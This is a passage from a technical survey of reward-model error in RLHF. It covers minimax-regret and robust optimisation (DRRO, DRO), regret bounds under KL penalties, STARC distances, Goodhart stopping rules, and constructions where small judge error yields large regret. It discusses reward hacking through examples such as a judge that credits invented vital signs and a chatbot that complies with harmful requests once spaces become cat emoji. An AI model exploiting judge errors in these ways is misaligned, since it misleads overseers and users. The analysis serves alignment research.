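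In the earlier example of invented vital signs, a radius of 1 is just large enough to include the true margin of −1. The minimax-regret policy invents readings in 52% of its notes, compared with 60% for the plug-in policy, and its regret under the true reward falls only from 1.02 to 0.86. The ball also contains rewards under which an invented reading is worth 3 points more than an honest omission, and most of the policy's inventing comes from limiting regret under those rewards. A developer who knows that such rewards are absurd should remove them from the ball before minimising regret.

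### Why many separate outputs weaken the hedge

A language model has far more than two outputs, and this changes the result. Under the worst reward in a sup-norm ball, the true reward is M above the judge's score for every output in some set S and M below it for all others. Constants cancel, so this is equivalent to raising S by 2M. The worst regret of μ is therefore

KL(μ‖π_j)/β + max over S of [ log(1 + π_j(S)(exp(2βM) − 1))/β − 2Mμ(S) ].

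Suppose the plug-in policy π_j gives no single output much probability. The adversary can then build a set with almost any total probability q under π_j, and can always choose one to which μ gives at most q. The bracket is then at least as large for μ as for the plug-in policy, and the KL term can only add to it. So no policy has a lower worst-case regret than the plug-in policy, up to a small error due to outputs being discrete.

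If both outputs in the example above come in thousands of wordings, and the judge's error can differ from one wording to the next, the plug-in policy's worst-case regret is 0.81 and no other policy improves on it. Moving to 0.45 helps only if all wordings of the doubtful output share the same error. Judges often make shared errors, as when the auditor credited every invented reading, but a plain sup-norm ball over strings does not encode that. To hedge usefully, a developer would have to define the ball over kinds of output and know which kinds matter.

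### Minimax regret without the penalty

Wang and colleagues call their method distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO). It has no KL penalty, so regret is the average reward forgone. The judge's scores for the n possible responses to a prompt are j_1 ≥ j_2 ≥ … ≥ j_n, and μ_i is the probability that the policy gives response i.

A policy's value is linear in the reward, so only the average of users' rewards matters. Shifting every user's rewards by the same vector can produce any average within distance M of the judge, and no distribution within Wasserstein distance M has an average farther away. A sharply divided population and a unanimous one therefore lead to the same policy if their averages match.

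The problem then separates by prompt if the policy can choose its distribution for each prompt independently. The worst reward for the whole problem combines the worst rewards for the individual prompts, and the best policy combines the best policies for those prompts. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can only approximate this solution.

For one prompt, the adversary chooses both the error in the rewards and the rival policy that makes μ look worst. For a given rival, the worst error under an L_p limit adds M times the distance between the rival and μ, measured in the dual norm (for p = 1, the largest difference in any one probability; for the sup-norm, the sum of all the differences). The total is convex in the rival, so a rival that always gives one response is enough. The worst regret is

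max over i of [ j_i − Σ μ_k j_k + M‖e_i − μ‖ ],

where e_i is the policy that always gives response i. Minimax regret is NP-hard in general decision processes, but here the adversary has only n rivals to compare, one for each response.

With an L1 ball, the distance ‖e_i − μ‖ is 1 − μ_i, and the worst regret becomes

M + max over i of ( j_i − Mμ_i ) − Σ μ_k j_k.

The adversary can use the whole allowance to raise the reward of the single response with the highest j_i − Mμ_i. This response has a high score but too little probability for that score.

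The minimising policy follows a water-filling rule. There is a threshold t, and every response except the top one receives probability (j_i − t)/M if its score is above t and zero otherwise. The top response receives the rest. The threshold is the lowest one that meets two conditions:

- The scores' excesses over t add up to at most M, so that the probabilities fit.
- The top response's leads over all responses scoring above t add up to at most M, so that hedging is worth its cost.

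With scores of 3, 2 and 0 and a radius of 2, the first condition gives (3 − t) + (2 − t) = 2, so t is 1.5. The second condition also holds, because the top response leads the second by only 1. The second response gets (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, the third gets nothing, and the first gets 0.75.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead maximises the lowest value over the same ball. This means maximising the average score minus M times the largest probability the policy gives any response. The solution always splits probability evenly among some number of the highest-scoring responses.

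| Policy | Average judge score | Largest regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DRRO (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| DRO (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1 |

DRO has a larger worst-case regret than the plug-in policy because it would forgo 1.5 points if the top response's true score were 5 instead of 3. DRRO does not hedge until the radius exceeds 1, the gap between the top two scores, and it gives the third response no probability until the radius exceeds 5.

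DRRO's plug-in policy already puts all its probability on the top response, so DRRO, unlike the KL-regularised solution, can never put more there than its plug-in policy does. The two theories agree as β grows without bound. In the example with margins from −0.5 to 2.5, the minimax-regret probability of the higher-scoring output rises from 0.45 to 0.83 in this limit, the same value DRRO gives, while its probability under the plug-in policy goes to 1.

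The second condition has a large effect when there are many alternatives. Suppose one response scores 3, a thousand others score 2, and the radius is again 2. The adversary can raise only one alternative enough to matter, but the developer would have to hedge against all thousand. The top response leads each alternative by 1, so its leads add up to 1,000. This is far above the radius, so DRRO puts all its probability on the top response. DRO instead spreads its probability evenly over all 1,001 responses. DRRO would hedge here only if the radius were above 1,000.

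### From the theorem to a training algorithm

No one can list every response to a prompt, and training adjusts a model's parameters rather than setting each response's probability directly. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the solution into a change to the reward. Differentiating the worst-case regret shows that the developer should train on the judge's score plus a bonus of M for the single response with the highest j_i − Mμ_i. The bonus raises that response's probability, which is too low for its score.

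The response that deserves the bonus may never appear in a sample. The algorithm therefore replaces the maximum with a soft maximum,

τ log Σ exp( (j_i − Mμ_i)/τ ),

which spreads the bonus over responses in proportion to exp((j_i − Mμ_i)/τ). The algorithm estimates these shares from a group of responses that the current model produces, giving each one an importance weight to correct for how often the model would sample it. The rest is ordinary GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the others in its group. The extra computation is negligible, because generation already supplies the probabilities.

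The soft maximum exceeds the true maximum by up to τ log n, where n is the number of possible responses. In the experiments, τ is 2 and responses have up to 128 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, n is about 10^640, so the gap can be as large as about 2,900 points, whereas training gains are one to three points. Nonsense strings far outnumber sensible ones and would dominate the soft maximum unless the judge scored them more than a thousand points lower.

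Sampling adds another error. Wang and colleagues bound this error, but the number of samples their bound requires grows with the square of the ratio of the largest importance weight to the average. For 95% confidence, a group of 16 samples is enough only if the largest weight is at most 1.35 times the average. The weights contain the inverse of each response's probability, which can vary by many orders of magnitude.

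The probability of a complete response is too small to use directly, so the implementation rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 within each group and shrinks the radius to match. Wang and colleagues describe this as a numerical stabilisation of the same objective. Their justification assumes that each response has a probability of roughly 1/n, which holds only for a model that writes random strings.

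In the published formula, one very rare response can also shrink every bonus in the group to almost zero. With 16 responses of equal score, a rescaled radius of 40 and τ = 2, each response gets a bonus of 2.5 if all are equally likely. If one is a million times less likely than the rest, its importance weight dominates the total and every bonus falls below 0.0001. A 12% difference in probability per token is enough to produce such a ratio over 128 tokens. DRRO did beat ordinary GRPO in the experiments, but the water-filling theorem does not explain why.

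The final version also lets the radius grow during training. The average size of the judge's error on the current policy's outputs is at most

( KL(μ‖π) + log E_π[exp(λ|j − h|)] ) / λ

for any positive λ. Only the KL term changes as the policy moves away from the base model, so the algorithm adds a multiple of this divergence to the radius. The inequality limits an average error on the policy's own outputs, however, whereas the radius of an L1 ball limits the sum of errors over all responses. A radius that depends on the policy also means that different policies face different sets of rewards. The minimax theorem assumes a single fixed set, so its guarantee no longer applies.

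### When DRRO does better than DRO

Wang and colleagues prove that if the judge ranks all responses correctly, DRRO achieves at least as much true reward as DRO with the same radius. The judge's scores can be badly scaled, as long as a higher score always means a better response. The result holds because DRRO gives at least as much probability as DRO to the top response, to the top two together, and so on down the ranking, and moving probability to better responses raises the average true reward.

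The theorem supports the claim that DRRO is less pessimistic, but it does not show that hedging is worthwhile. If the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the plug-in policy picks the best one and does at least as well as either robust method. Reward hacking occurs when the ranking is wrong, and the order of the three methods can then reverse. In the three-response example, suppose the first response has a true reward of 1 instead of 3, an error still within the radius. DRO then earns 1.5, DRRO 1.25 and the plug-in policy 1.

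In a second comparison, the ball limits the average error weighted by c(x), the share of the reward model's training data that falls on response x. As with the L1 ball weighted by π, DRO subtracts M times the largest ratio, here μ(x)/c(x). DRRO instead uses |μ′(x) − μ(x)|/c(x) for each rival policy μ′. If two policies give probabilities of 0.32 and 0.30 to a response with coverage 0.001, DRO's ratio for the first policy is 320, while DRRO's ratio for the pair is 20. DRRO's ratio is smaller because an error on that response changes both policies' estimated rewards by nearly the same amount, so it has little effect on which policy is better.

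DRO's regret is at most 2M times the absolute ratio of the best policy, and DRRO's is at most 2M times the largest relative ratio between the best policy and any rival that is optimal for some reward in the ball. Wang and colleagues argue that this explains why DRO's guarantee can be looser than DRRO's, but it can also be tighter. If the best policy never produces any response at more than twice its coverage, DRO's bound is at most 4M. DRRO's bound rises to at least 600M if even one such rival gives probability 0.3 to a response that has coverage 0.001 and that the best policy never produces. A tight bound for DRO requires good data only on the best policy's responses, while one for DRRO also requires good data on the responses of every such rival.

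### What happens when the radius is large

A developer who knows very little about the true reward might choose a very large radius to be safe. For DRRO, once every response receives some probability, the solution is

μ_i = 1/n + (j_i − average score)/M.

With scores of 3, 2 and 0, a radius of 10 gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17, and a radius of 100 gives 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32. As the radius M grows, the policy approaches uniform. Wang and colleagues call this limit complete hedging and regard it as the right behaviour. They say the formula holds once M exceeds the sum of all responses' leads over the worst response, but their theorem's second condition also requires M to be at least the sum of the top response's leads over the others.

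A language model following the uniform policy picks tokens at random, so almost everything it writes is nonsense. This policy minimises worst-case regret when the ball is large enough, because the ball then contains, for every string, a reward under which that string is worth more than all the others combined. The developer knows that nonsense is not worth that much, but a ball defined only by distance from the judge's scores does not take that knowledge into account.

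The default settings are closer to this limit than they may appear. The default rescaled radius is 2.5 times the group size, which is equivalent under the paper's conversion to 2.5 points for every possible string. If the top response scores less than 2.5 points above the average string, the exact solution gives no response more than twice its uniform probability. If its lead is larger, the solution can leave most of the probability on the top response. The algorithm avoids writing nonsense because it departs from the theorem by giving bonuses only to responses that the current model has sampled, and the current model rarely samples random strings.

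Adding the KL penalty does not change the limit as the radius grows. In the two-output example, raising the sup-norm radius from 0.75 to 7.5 moves the doubtful output's probability from 0.45 to 0.495, and it approaches one half even though the base model gave that output a probability of only 0.01. With more outputs, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over everything the base model could write. This takes a larger radius when individual outputs are improbable, because the plug-in policy stays close to optimal until 1/(2βM) is as small as the probability of a single output. Long texts therefore require an enormous radius, but an ordinary one is enough for yes-or-no answers. Maximising worst-case value over an L2 ball measured under the base model leads instead to the base model itself, which is a far safer limit.

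Minimising worst-case regret can favour poorly covered responses even when errors are weighted by coverage. When the radius is large and any policy may serve as a rival, the worst regret is roughly M times the largest value of max(μ(x), 1 − μ(x))/c(x). If the response with the least coverage has at most half the coverage of any other, the minimising policy gives it a probability of one half. The ball hardly limits how good or bad that response could be, so always producing it and never producing it both risk a huge regret. In their coverage analysis, Wang and colleagues consider only policies within a fixed divergence of the initial model, both as candidates and as rivals. This restriction, rather than the regret criterion, keeps the policy away from unchecked text.

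## How upper bounds on regret are derived

Suppose a developer corrects the judge with a few labels and then trains on the recalibrated reward r without hedging. This produces the tilt π_r, whose regret is exactly KL(π_r‖π_h)/β. Nobody can compute this regret in practice, because it depends on the true reward of every output. An upper bound replaces it with quantities that the developer can estimate or is willing to assume. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove one such bound, and an exact formula in their proof leads to several others.

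### The path from the trained reward to the true reward

Write Δ = h − r for the error that remains after the correction. The reward r_t = r + tΔ moves in a straight line from r at t = 0 to h at t = 1. Each point on the line has its own tilt π_t, so the tilts start at the trained policy π_r and end at the ideal policy π_h. Let

A(t) = log Σ π(x) exp(βr_t(x))

be the logarithm of the normalising constant at t. Differentiating the sum multiplies each term by βΔ(x), and dividing by the sum turns the result into an average over π_t. Differentiating again gives a variance:

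A′(t) = β E_{π_t}[Δ]

A″(t) = β² Var_{π_t}(Δ).

Regret enters through the ratio of the two policies. For a single output x, log(π_r(x)/π_h(x)) equals A(1) − A(0) − βΔ(x). Averaging this over outputs from π_r gives

KL(π_r‖π_h) = A(1) − A(0) − A′(0),

which is the height of A at the end of the path above the tangent drawn at its start. By Taylor's theorem, this height is the integral of (1 − t)A″(t). Dividing by β gives the regret:

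regret = β ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{π_t}(h − r) dt.

This is still an equality. A constant error has no variance, so it adds no regret. An error adds almost no regret if it affects only outputs that every tilt along the path almost never produces. The weight 1 − t is largest at the trained policy and falls to zero at the ideal one, so errors on outputs that the trained policy is likely to produce contribute most to regret.

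### The coverage bound

The developer has labels from the query distribution ρ, not from the tilts along the path. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore replace each variance under π_t with a variance under ρ, in three steps:

- The variance under π_t is the smallest average squared distance between Δ and any constant. Measuring the distance from the mean of Δ under ρ instead can only increase it.
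- An average over π_t equals an average over ρ in which each output has weight π_t(x)/ρ(x). Replacing every weight with the largest one can only increase the average.
- The largest weight depends on t. Replacing it with the largest weight anywhere on the path lets it come out of the integral, and the integral of 1 − t is 1/2.

The result is their Theorem 1:

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r),

where the coverage factor C is the largest value of π_t(x)/ρ(x) over all outputs and all points on the path. It is never below 1, and it is infinite if ρ never produces something that the base model can write. The variance is the recalibration error. A developer can estimate it from labels, preferably fresh ones, because a judge fitted to a set of labels will look too accurate on that same set.

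The coverage factor still depends on the unknown h. If the error ball is convex and contains both r and h, it contains the whole path between them, so the largest ratio over all rewards in the ball is an upper bound on the coverage factor. The envelope is the ρ that minimises this bound.

### Bounds without a query distribution

Two simpler bounds do not involve ρ. The first is the oscillation of h − r, by the argument already given for the plug-in policy. The second combines the exact integral with Popoviciu's inequality, which states that a quantity with oscillation w has variance at most w²/4 under any distribution. Substituting this into the integral gives

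regret ≤ β × osc(h − r)² / 8.

This quadratic bound is the smaller of the two when β times the oscillation is below 8. For the plug-in policy and a sup-norm ball of radius M, the oscillation is at most 2M, so the two bounds are 2M and βM²/2.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also apply Popoviciu's inequality, but to the variance under ρ in their theorem. If the ball caps the oscillation of each correction at S, then h − r has oscillation at most 2S, and they obtain (β/2)S²C. Applying the inequality directly to the integral gives (β/2)S², which does not depend on ρ and is never larger because C is at least 1. A bound with the coverage factor C is therefore useful only when labels show that the variance under ρ is well below S².

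### A worked case

In the earlier toy case of invented vital signs, suppose β is raised from 5 to 6. The base model produces the bad output, an invented note, with probability 0.01, and the judge gives it +1 instead of −1. The judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is 0.04, yet the plug-in policy produces the bad output 80% of the time. Its regret is 1.34, of which 0.80 is lost reward and 0.53 is the penalty for moving away from the base model.

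With ρ equal to the base model, the coverage bound is 9.54. The table shows how each step of the proof raises the value.

| Stage of the proof | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact regret | 1.34 |
| After measuring the error from its mean under ρ | 2.79 |
| After using the largest ratio at each t | 2.84 |
| After using the largest ratio on the whole path | 9.54 |

The last step loosens the bound by far the most. At the start of the path, the bad output is 80 times as likely as under the base model. Its probability falls from 80% to 17% a quarter of the way along and is back at 1% by halfway, but the theorem applies the ratio of 80 to the entire path. Measuring errors from the base model's mean instead of the trained policy's roughly doubles the value, because the trained policy usually produces the bad output. The variance under the trained policy is 0.63, while the average squared distance from the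 base model's mean error is 3.15.

A better query distribution cannot fully fix this. For any ρ, C × Var_ρ(h − r) is at least the variance at every point on the path. At some point on the path the bad output has probability one half and the variance is 1, so the coverage bound cannot fall below 3. The best ρ produces the bad output 45% of the time and gives a bound of 5.3. The oscillation bound is 2 and the quadratic bound is 3, and both are simpler to calculate.

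The order changes once the developer has corrected most of the error. Suppose the developer uses the labels to recalibrate the bad output's reward to −0.9, leaving an error of 0.1.

| | Uncorrected judge | Corrected judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 1.34 | 0.000001 |
| Coverage bound with ρ = π | 9.54 | 0.0003 |
| Oscillation bound | 2 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic bound | 3 | 0.0075 |

Every tilt between −0.9 and −1 makes the bad output rarer than it is under the base model, so the coverage factor is only 1.01. The remaining error is on an output that hardly ever appears. The coverage bound accounts for this, while the other two bounds allow for the output appearing at any frequency.

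### Why regret grows with the square of the error

Without a KL penalty, training on r selects the output with the highest score. A small error can reverse the order of two outputs whose true rewards are close, and the policy then switches completely from one to the other. If no score is off by more than M, the regret can be as large as 2M, so worst-case regret grows linearly with the error bound.

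With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly as the reward changes. The ideal policy π_h maximises the objective J, so the slope there is zero and a small displacement lowers J by an amount proportional to its square. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, make this precise by differentiating J with respect to the reward used in training. Each derivative is a weighted sum of the remaining errors h − r, so it is zero when there are no errors. Their regret bound is β times the average squared error under a tilt somewhere between π_r and π_h, times a constant that depends on the penalty.

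The squared rate therefore also holds for penalties other than the KL divergence. The constant is the largest value of 1/(x f″(x)), where x is the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base model, and f defines the penalty. This constant is 1 for the usual KL penalty and stays below 1 if the developer adds a chi-squared term. For the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base model's outputs instead of the trained policy's, it is the largest value of x, which can be very large.

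The tilt between π_r and π_h is unknown, but the bound doesn't require it if the judge never underrates an output. In that case, moving from π_h towards π_r shifts probability to the outputs with the largest errors, so the average squared error is highest under the trained policy. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound regret by β times the average squared error on the trained policy's outputs. Computing the integral exactly reduces the factor to β/2, which gives a bound of 9.6 for the uncorrected judge above.

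Ji and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly chooses among K options and sees a noisy reward each time. After t rounds, the error in each option's estimated reward is roughly √(K/t). Total regret over T rounds therefore grows like √(KT) if each round's regret is proportional to the error, but only like βK log T if it is β times the squared error. They prove an upper bound that is larger than βK log T by a factor of log T, and a nearly matching lower bound.

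The advantage disappears when β exceeds about √(T/K). The penalty is then too weak relative to the errors, and regret again grows like √(KT), independent of β. Similarly, the quadratic bound βM²/2 is smaller than 2M only when βM is below 4. In simulations with four options and a million rounds, Ji and colleagues found that worst-case regret kept growing like √T without a penalty, while with a penalty its growth gradually slowed, most clearly for small β. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proved logarithmic growth for general classes of reward functions, but its bound has an extra factor of K when applied to K separate options.

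For a developer buying labels, the squared rate means that halving the regret takes about twice as many labels, instead of four times as many. These labels can be human comparisons, which don't reveal the overall level of the reward, because the error that has to be bounded doesn't depend on that level. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) bounds the average squared difference between the reward model's errors on two outputs drawn from the base model. If the draws are independent, this average is exactly 2 Var_π(h − r), which is twice the recalibration error in Theorem 1 when ρ = π.

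The average error under the base model bounds regret, but with a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, observe that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no tilt can change an output's probability by more than a factor of exp(β) in either direction. They use this to prove fast rates for a learner that trains on its current estimate without adding optimism or pessimism, but their regret bound contains the factor exp(β). In the worked case, replacing the coverage factor of 80 with exp(6), about 403, raises the bound from 9.54 to 48.

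The squared rate also applies only to the whole objective. For small errors, the average true reward of π_r differs from that of π_h by about β times the covariance of h and h − r under π_h, which is linear in the error. An opposite change in the KL penalty cancels this term, so a policy with very small regret can have noticeably lower true reward than π_h while staying closer to the base model. The bound βM²/2 therefore does not limit the loss in true reward alone.

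The KL penalty does not always make learning faster. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures only the reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model ranks highest. If the best response leads all others by a fixed margin under every candidate reward, this loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, while KL-regularised regret falls as 1/n. Once the reward model's errors are small relative to the margin, its top-ranked response is the best one and the loss is zero, but the KL-regularised policy still has slightly wrong probabilities. The margin assumption is hard to satisfy for text, because two wordings of the same answer can have almost equal rewards.

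### Distances that bound regret in both directions

A good distance between r and h should guarantee low regret when it is small. It should also be large only when high regret is possible, since otherwise it would rule out harmless judges. Ordinary L2 distance meets neither condition when there is no penalty. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing which policy is best. Multiplying the same reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

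In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) construct distances that pass both tests in Markov decision processes. They first standardise each reward by removing changes that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One such change is potential shaping, which adds a reward to each step that depends only on the states before and after it. Over a whole trajectory, these added rewards sum to a constant set by the starting state. They then divide each standardised reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that divides by the L2 norm and halves the final distance, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

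Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of a policy under two rewards R₁ and R₂, without a KL penalty. Suppose optimising R₂ replaces policy μ₁ with a policy μ₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every such pair,

J₁(μ₁) − J₁(μ₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

and that some pair loses at least L times the same product. The constants U and L are positive and depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors, so in this sense there is only one right answer.

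Skalse and colleagues also tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for the earlier distances EPIC and DARD. Estimating a STARC distance from samples was less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of the correct value of 0, probably because noise adds to every absolute difference. The ranking of the test rewards was still as expected.

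These guarantees do not carry over to training with a KL penalty, because the size of the reward then matters. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the tilt as doubling β. If the output with base probability 0.01 is truly worth 1 and the judge gives it 2, the STARC distance is zero but the regret at β = 6 is 0.036. Regret can also be small when the STARC distance is at its maximum. This happens if the judge scores the same output at +0.01 when its true value is −0.01, since the quadratic bound then limits regret to 0.0003.

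The exact integral suggests the right replacement, which is the variance of the error under the trained policy. Along the path, no output's probability differs from its probability under π_r by more than a factor of exp(β × osc(h − r)). The regret therefore lies within that factor, in either direction, of

(β/2) × Var_{π_r}(h − r).

If β times the oscillation is 0.1, this estimate is accurate to within about 11%. In the worked case, the product is 12 for the uncorrected judge, so the factor is about 160,000 and the two-way bound gives almost no information.

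### Stopping at a known angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses one member of the STARC family, the angle between two rewards after removing the parts that no change of policy can affect. If the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, the set of possible rewards is a cone instead of a ball. The paper examines how far the developer can optimise the proxy before some reward in the cone starts to fall.

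Represent each policy by its visitation frequencies, as Regan and Boutilier do, and consider a move from one policy to another. Divide the gain in proxy reward by the length of the move. The result is the length of the proxy vector times the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the move. A true reward can point up to θ further away from the move than the proxy does. If these two angles add up to more than 90°, the move can lower the true reward. The move is therefore safe for every reward in the cone exactly when the gain per unit of distance is at least sin(θ) times the length of the proxy vector. (Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180°, but beyond 90° the cone always contains a reward that the move lowers.)

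During steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking as the policy runs into the limits of what is possible. The developer stops when the gain falls below the threshold, which for θ = 30° is half the gain from a step of the same length straight along the proxy. Among the policies on the training path, the one at this point has the highest worst-case value over rewards of a fixed length in the cone.

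In gridworlds and random environments, optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule loses reward because it is based on the worst case and stops as soon as any one reward in the cone would fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise.

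Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret of the policy at which training stops. When both rewards are scaled to length 1, this regret is at most the largest distance between any two policies minus cos(θ) times the distance travelled. This bound is loose. When the policy makes a single choice among several outputs and training starts from the uniform policy, the largest distance is √2 and the distance travelled is less than 1, so the bound stays above 0.41 even if the proxy is perfect (θ = 0).

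If the true angle is larger than the assumed θ, the rule can do as much harm as unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. But for a language model that produces whole outputs, the angle gives every possible string equal weight, so it depends mostly on how the two rewards score nonsensical strings.

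## Constructed cases where a small error causes large regret

Several papers show by construction that a small average error on ordinary outputs does not guarantee low regret. They choose a base model, a judge and a true reward so that the judge's average error is small but the resulting policy still has large regret. The upper bounds above also depend on another quantity, such as a coverage factor or a cap on oscillation. A guarantee that needed only the average error would be more useful, because a developer can estimate that average from a modest number of labels.

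### Accuracy on the training distribution

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution D guarantees a good policy. They measure the average absolute error under D as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is the true reward forgone, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. For given limits ε and L, they call D safe if every reward model with average error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

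If D gives every possible choice some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe, since the reward model must then be nearly right everywhere. For a policy that makes a single choice, it is enough that

ε < L × (the smallest probability D gives any output) / √2,

and this condition is tight up to the factor of √2. For text it is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens, so some string has a probability of at most 10^−500, and ε would have to be smaller still.

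For any fixed ε, it is easy to build a bad case from a policy that has regret of at least L and whose outputs together have probability below ε under D. The reward model gives these outputs the highest reward and is correct on everything else. It passes the test because it is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and by at most the full range of the reward, but optimising it can produce the bad policy. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests in every style its training data cover, but complies when its answer has a cat emoji in place of every space.

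Collecting different data does not always help. Suppose there are 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share any outputs. The probabilities that D gives to their outputs add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's share is no more than ε. With ε = 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough to make every choice of D unsafe. The same limit applies to the envelope. If, for each of the hundred styles, some reward in the ball could make it dominate, the smallest possible coverage factor is close to 100, and the average error must be correspondingly smaller to give the same bound.

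### Why a KL penalty does not remove the problem

Fluri and colleagues prove that, with regularisation, a small enough error guarantees less regret than the reference policy has, provided that D covers everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the regularised objective. But for any fixed error and penalty weight, they again find unsafe distributions. They also prove a version of this negative result for the usual pipeline, in which people compare pairs of the base model's responses and training uses a KL penalty. There, a small error can still allow large regret if every prompt has some bad response that the base model produces rarely enough.

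The penalty makes the construction harder, because the judge must overrate the bad output by enough to offset the penalty for moving away from the base model, but the extra overrating is small. Suppose the true reward is −1 for one bad output with base probability s and 0 for everything else, the judge's score is wrong only for the bad output, and β is 5. The table shows the judge's score for the bad output at which the plug-in policy produces it half the time.

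| Base probability s | Judge's score for the bad output | Root-mean-square error under π | Regret of the plug-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.76 | 0.0038 | 1.74 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.53 | 0.0000065 | 3.12 |

The required score grows only with the logarithm of 1/s, while the squared error's weight in the average falls in proportion to s. A judge's average error on ordinary outputs can therefore fall while the regret it causes rises. This rules out any guarantee for KL-regularised training that depends only on β and the average error under the base model.

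### A lower bound for every method

Another way of using the judge might give lower regret. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that draw responses from the base model and use the judge's scores to choose one, without changing the model's weights. The true reward h can be any function with E_π[(j − h)²] ≤ M², where j is the judge's score and π is the base model. Regret is how much less true reward a method gets than a comparison policy μ*, with no KL penalty.

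They define the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy as

C = E_μ*[ μ*(x)/π(x) ] = 1 + χ²(μ*‖π).

This is an average ratio, whereas the coverage factor in the earlier regret bound is the largest ratio. If μ* always gives the same response, and that response has base probability 1/32, then C is 32.

Their lower bound applies to any method. For every coverage level C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there are rewards in the ball and a comparison policy with coverage at most C for which the method's regret is at least M√C/4.

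Suppose the base model produces each of two good responses with probability 1/32, and the judge scores both 0.5. One is actually worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. Every other response is worth 0, and the judge scores it correctly, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.05. The scores would be the same if the values of the two good responses were swapped, so any method loses at least 0.2 on average in one of the two cases. More samples, a longer search or a better penalty cannot help, but a single label of either response would show which is better.

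Huang and colleagues' general proof uses an uninformative judge and an adversary who reacts to the method. If the method's policy is far from the base model, the adversary lowers the reward of the outputs the policy favours. If the policy stays close, the adversary raises the reward of a rare output that the policy rarely produces. As written, this proof can require a true reward far above the maximum that the paper otherwise assumes, but the example with two responses gives the same M√C rate with bounded rewards.

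### Best-of-N and the cost of drawing more samples

Best-of-N draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest judge score. If rewards lie between 0 and R, Huang and colleagues bound its regret, up to a constant factor, by

R C log(R/M)/N + M√N,

provided that N is at least a constant times C log(R/M). The first term covers the risk that the N samples contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's responses. The second comes from the judge's errors. Choosing among N samples can make no response more than N times as likely as before, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on the chosen responses is at most M√N.

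Raising N shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best compromise is to set N proportional to (RC log(R/M)/M)^(2/3), which makes regret proportional to M^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N improves this exponent in general. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | M C^(1/2) |
| Best-of-N with the best N | (RC)^(1/3) M^(2/3) |
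| Best-of-N when the largest ratio μ*(x)/π(x) is C∞ | M C∞^(1/2) |
| χ²-regularised sampling | M C^(1/2) |

For M = 0.001, the factor M^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger than M itself.

One of their constructions has three responses, and its bad response has base probability 1/(2N). Take N = 1,000 and M = 0.02.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8995 | 0 | 0 |
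| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.955 |
| Overrated | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 1 |

Best-of-50 nearly always samples the good response and rarely samples the overrated one, so its regret is 0.02. Best-of-1,000 samples the overrated response 39% of the time and always chooses it when it does, which raises the regret to 0.25. At 10,000 samples the regret is 0.63. More computation at inference can therefore increase regret, but this case is specific to Best-of-N. An ordinary tilt with β = 10 produces the overrated response less than 1% of the time and has a regret of about 0.006.

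### The method that matches the lower bound

Over an L2 ball under π, a policy's worst-case value is its average judge score minus M√C(μ), where C(μ) = 1 + χ²(μ‖π). Let μ̂ be the policy that maximises this lowered score, with no KL term. For every reward h in the ball,

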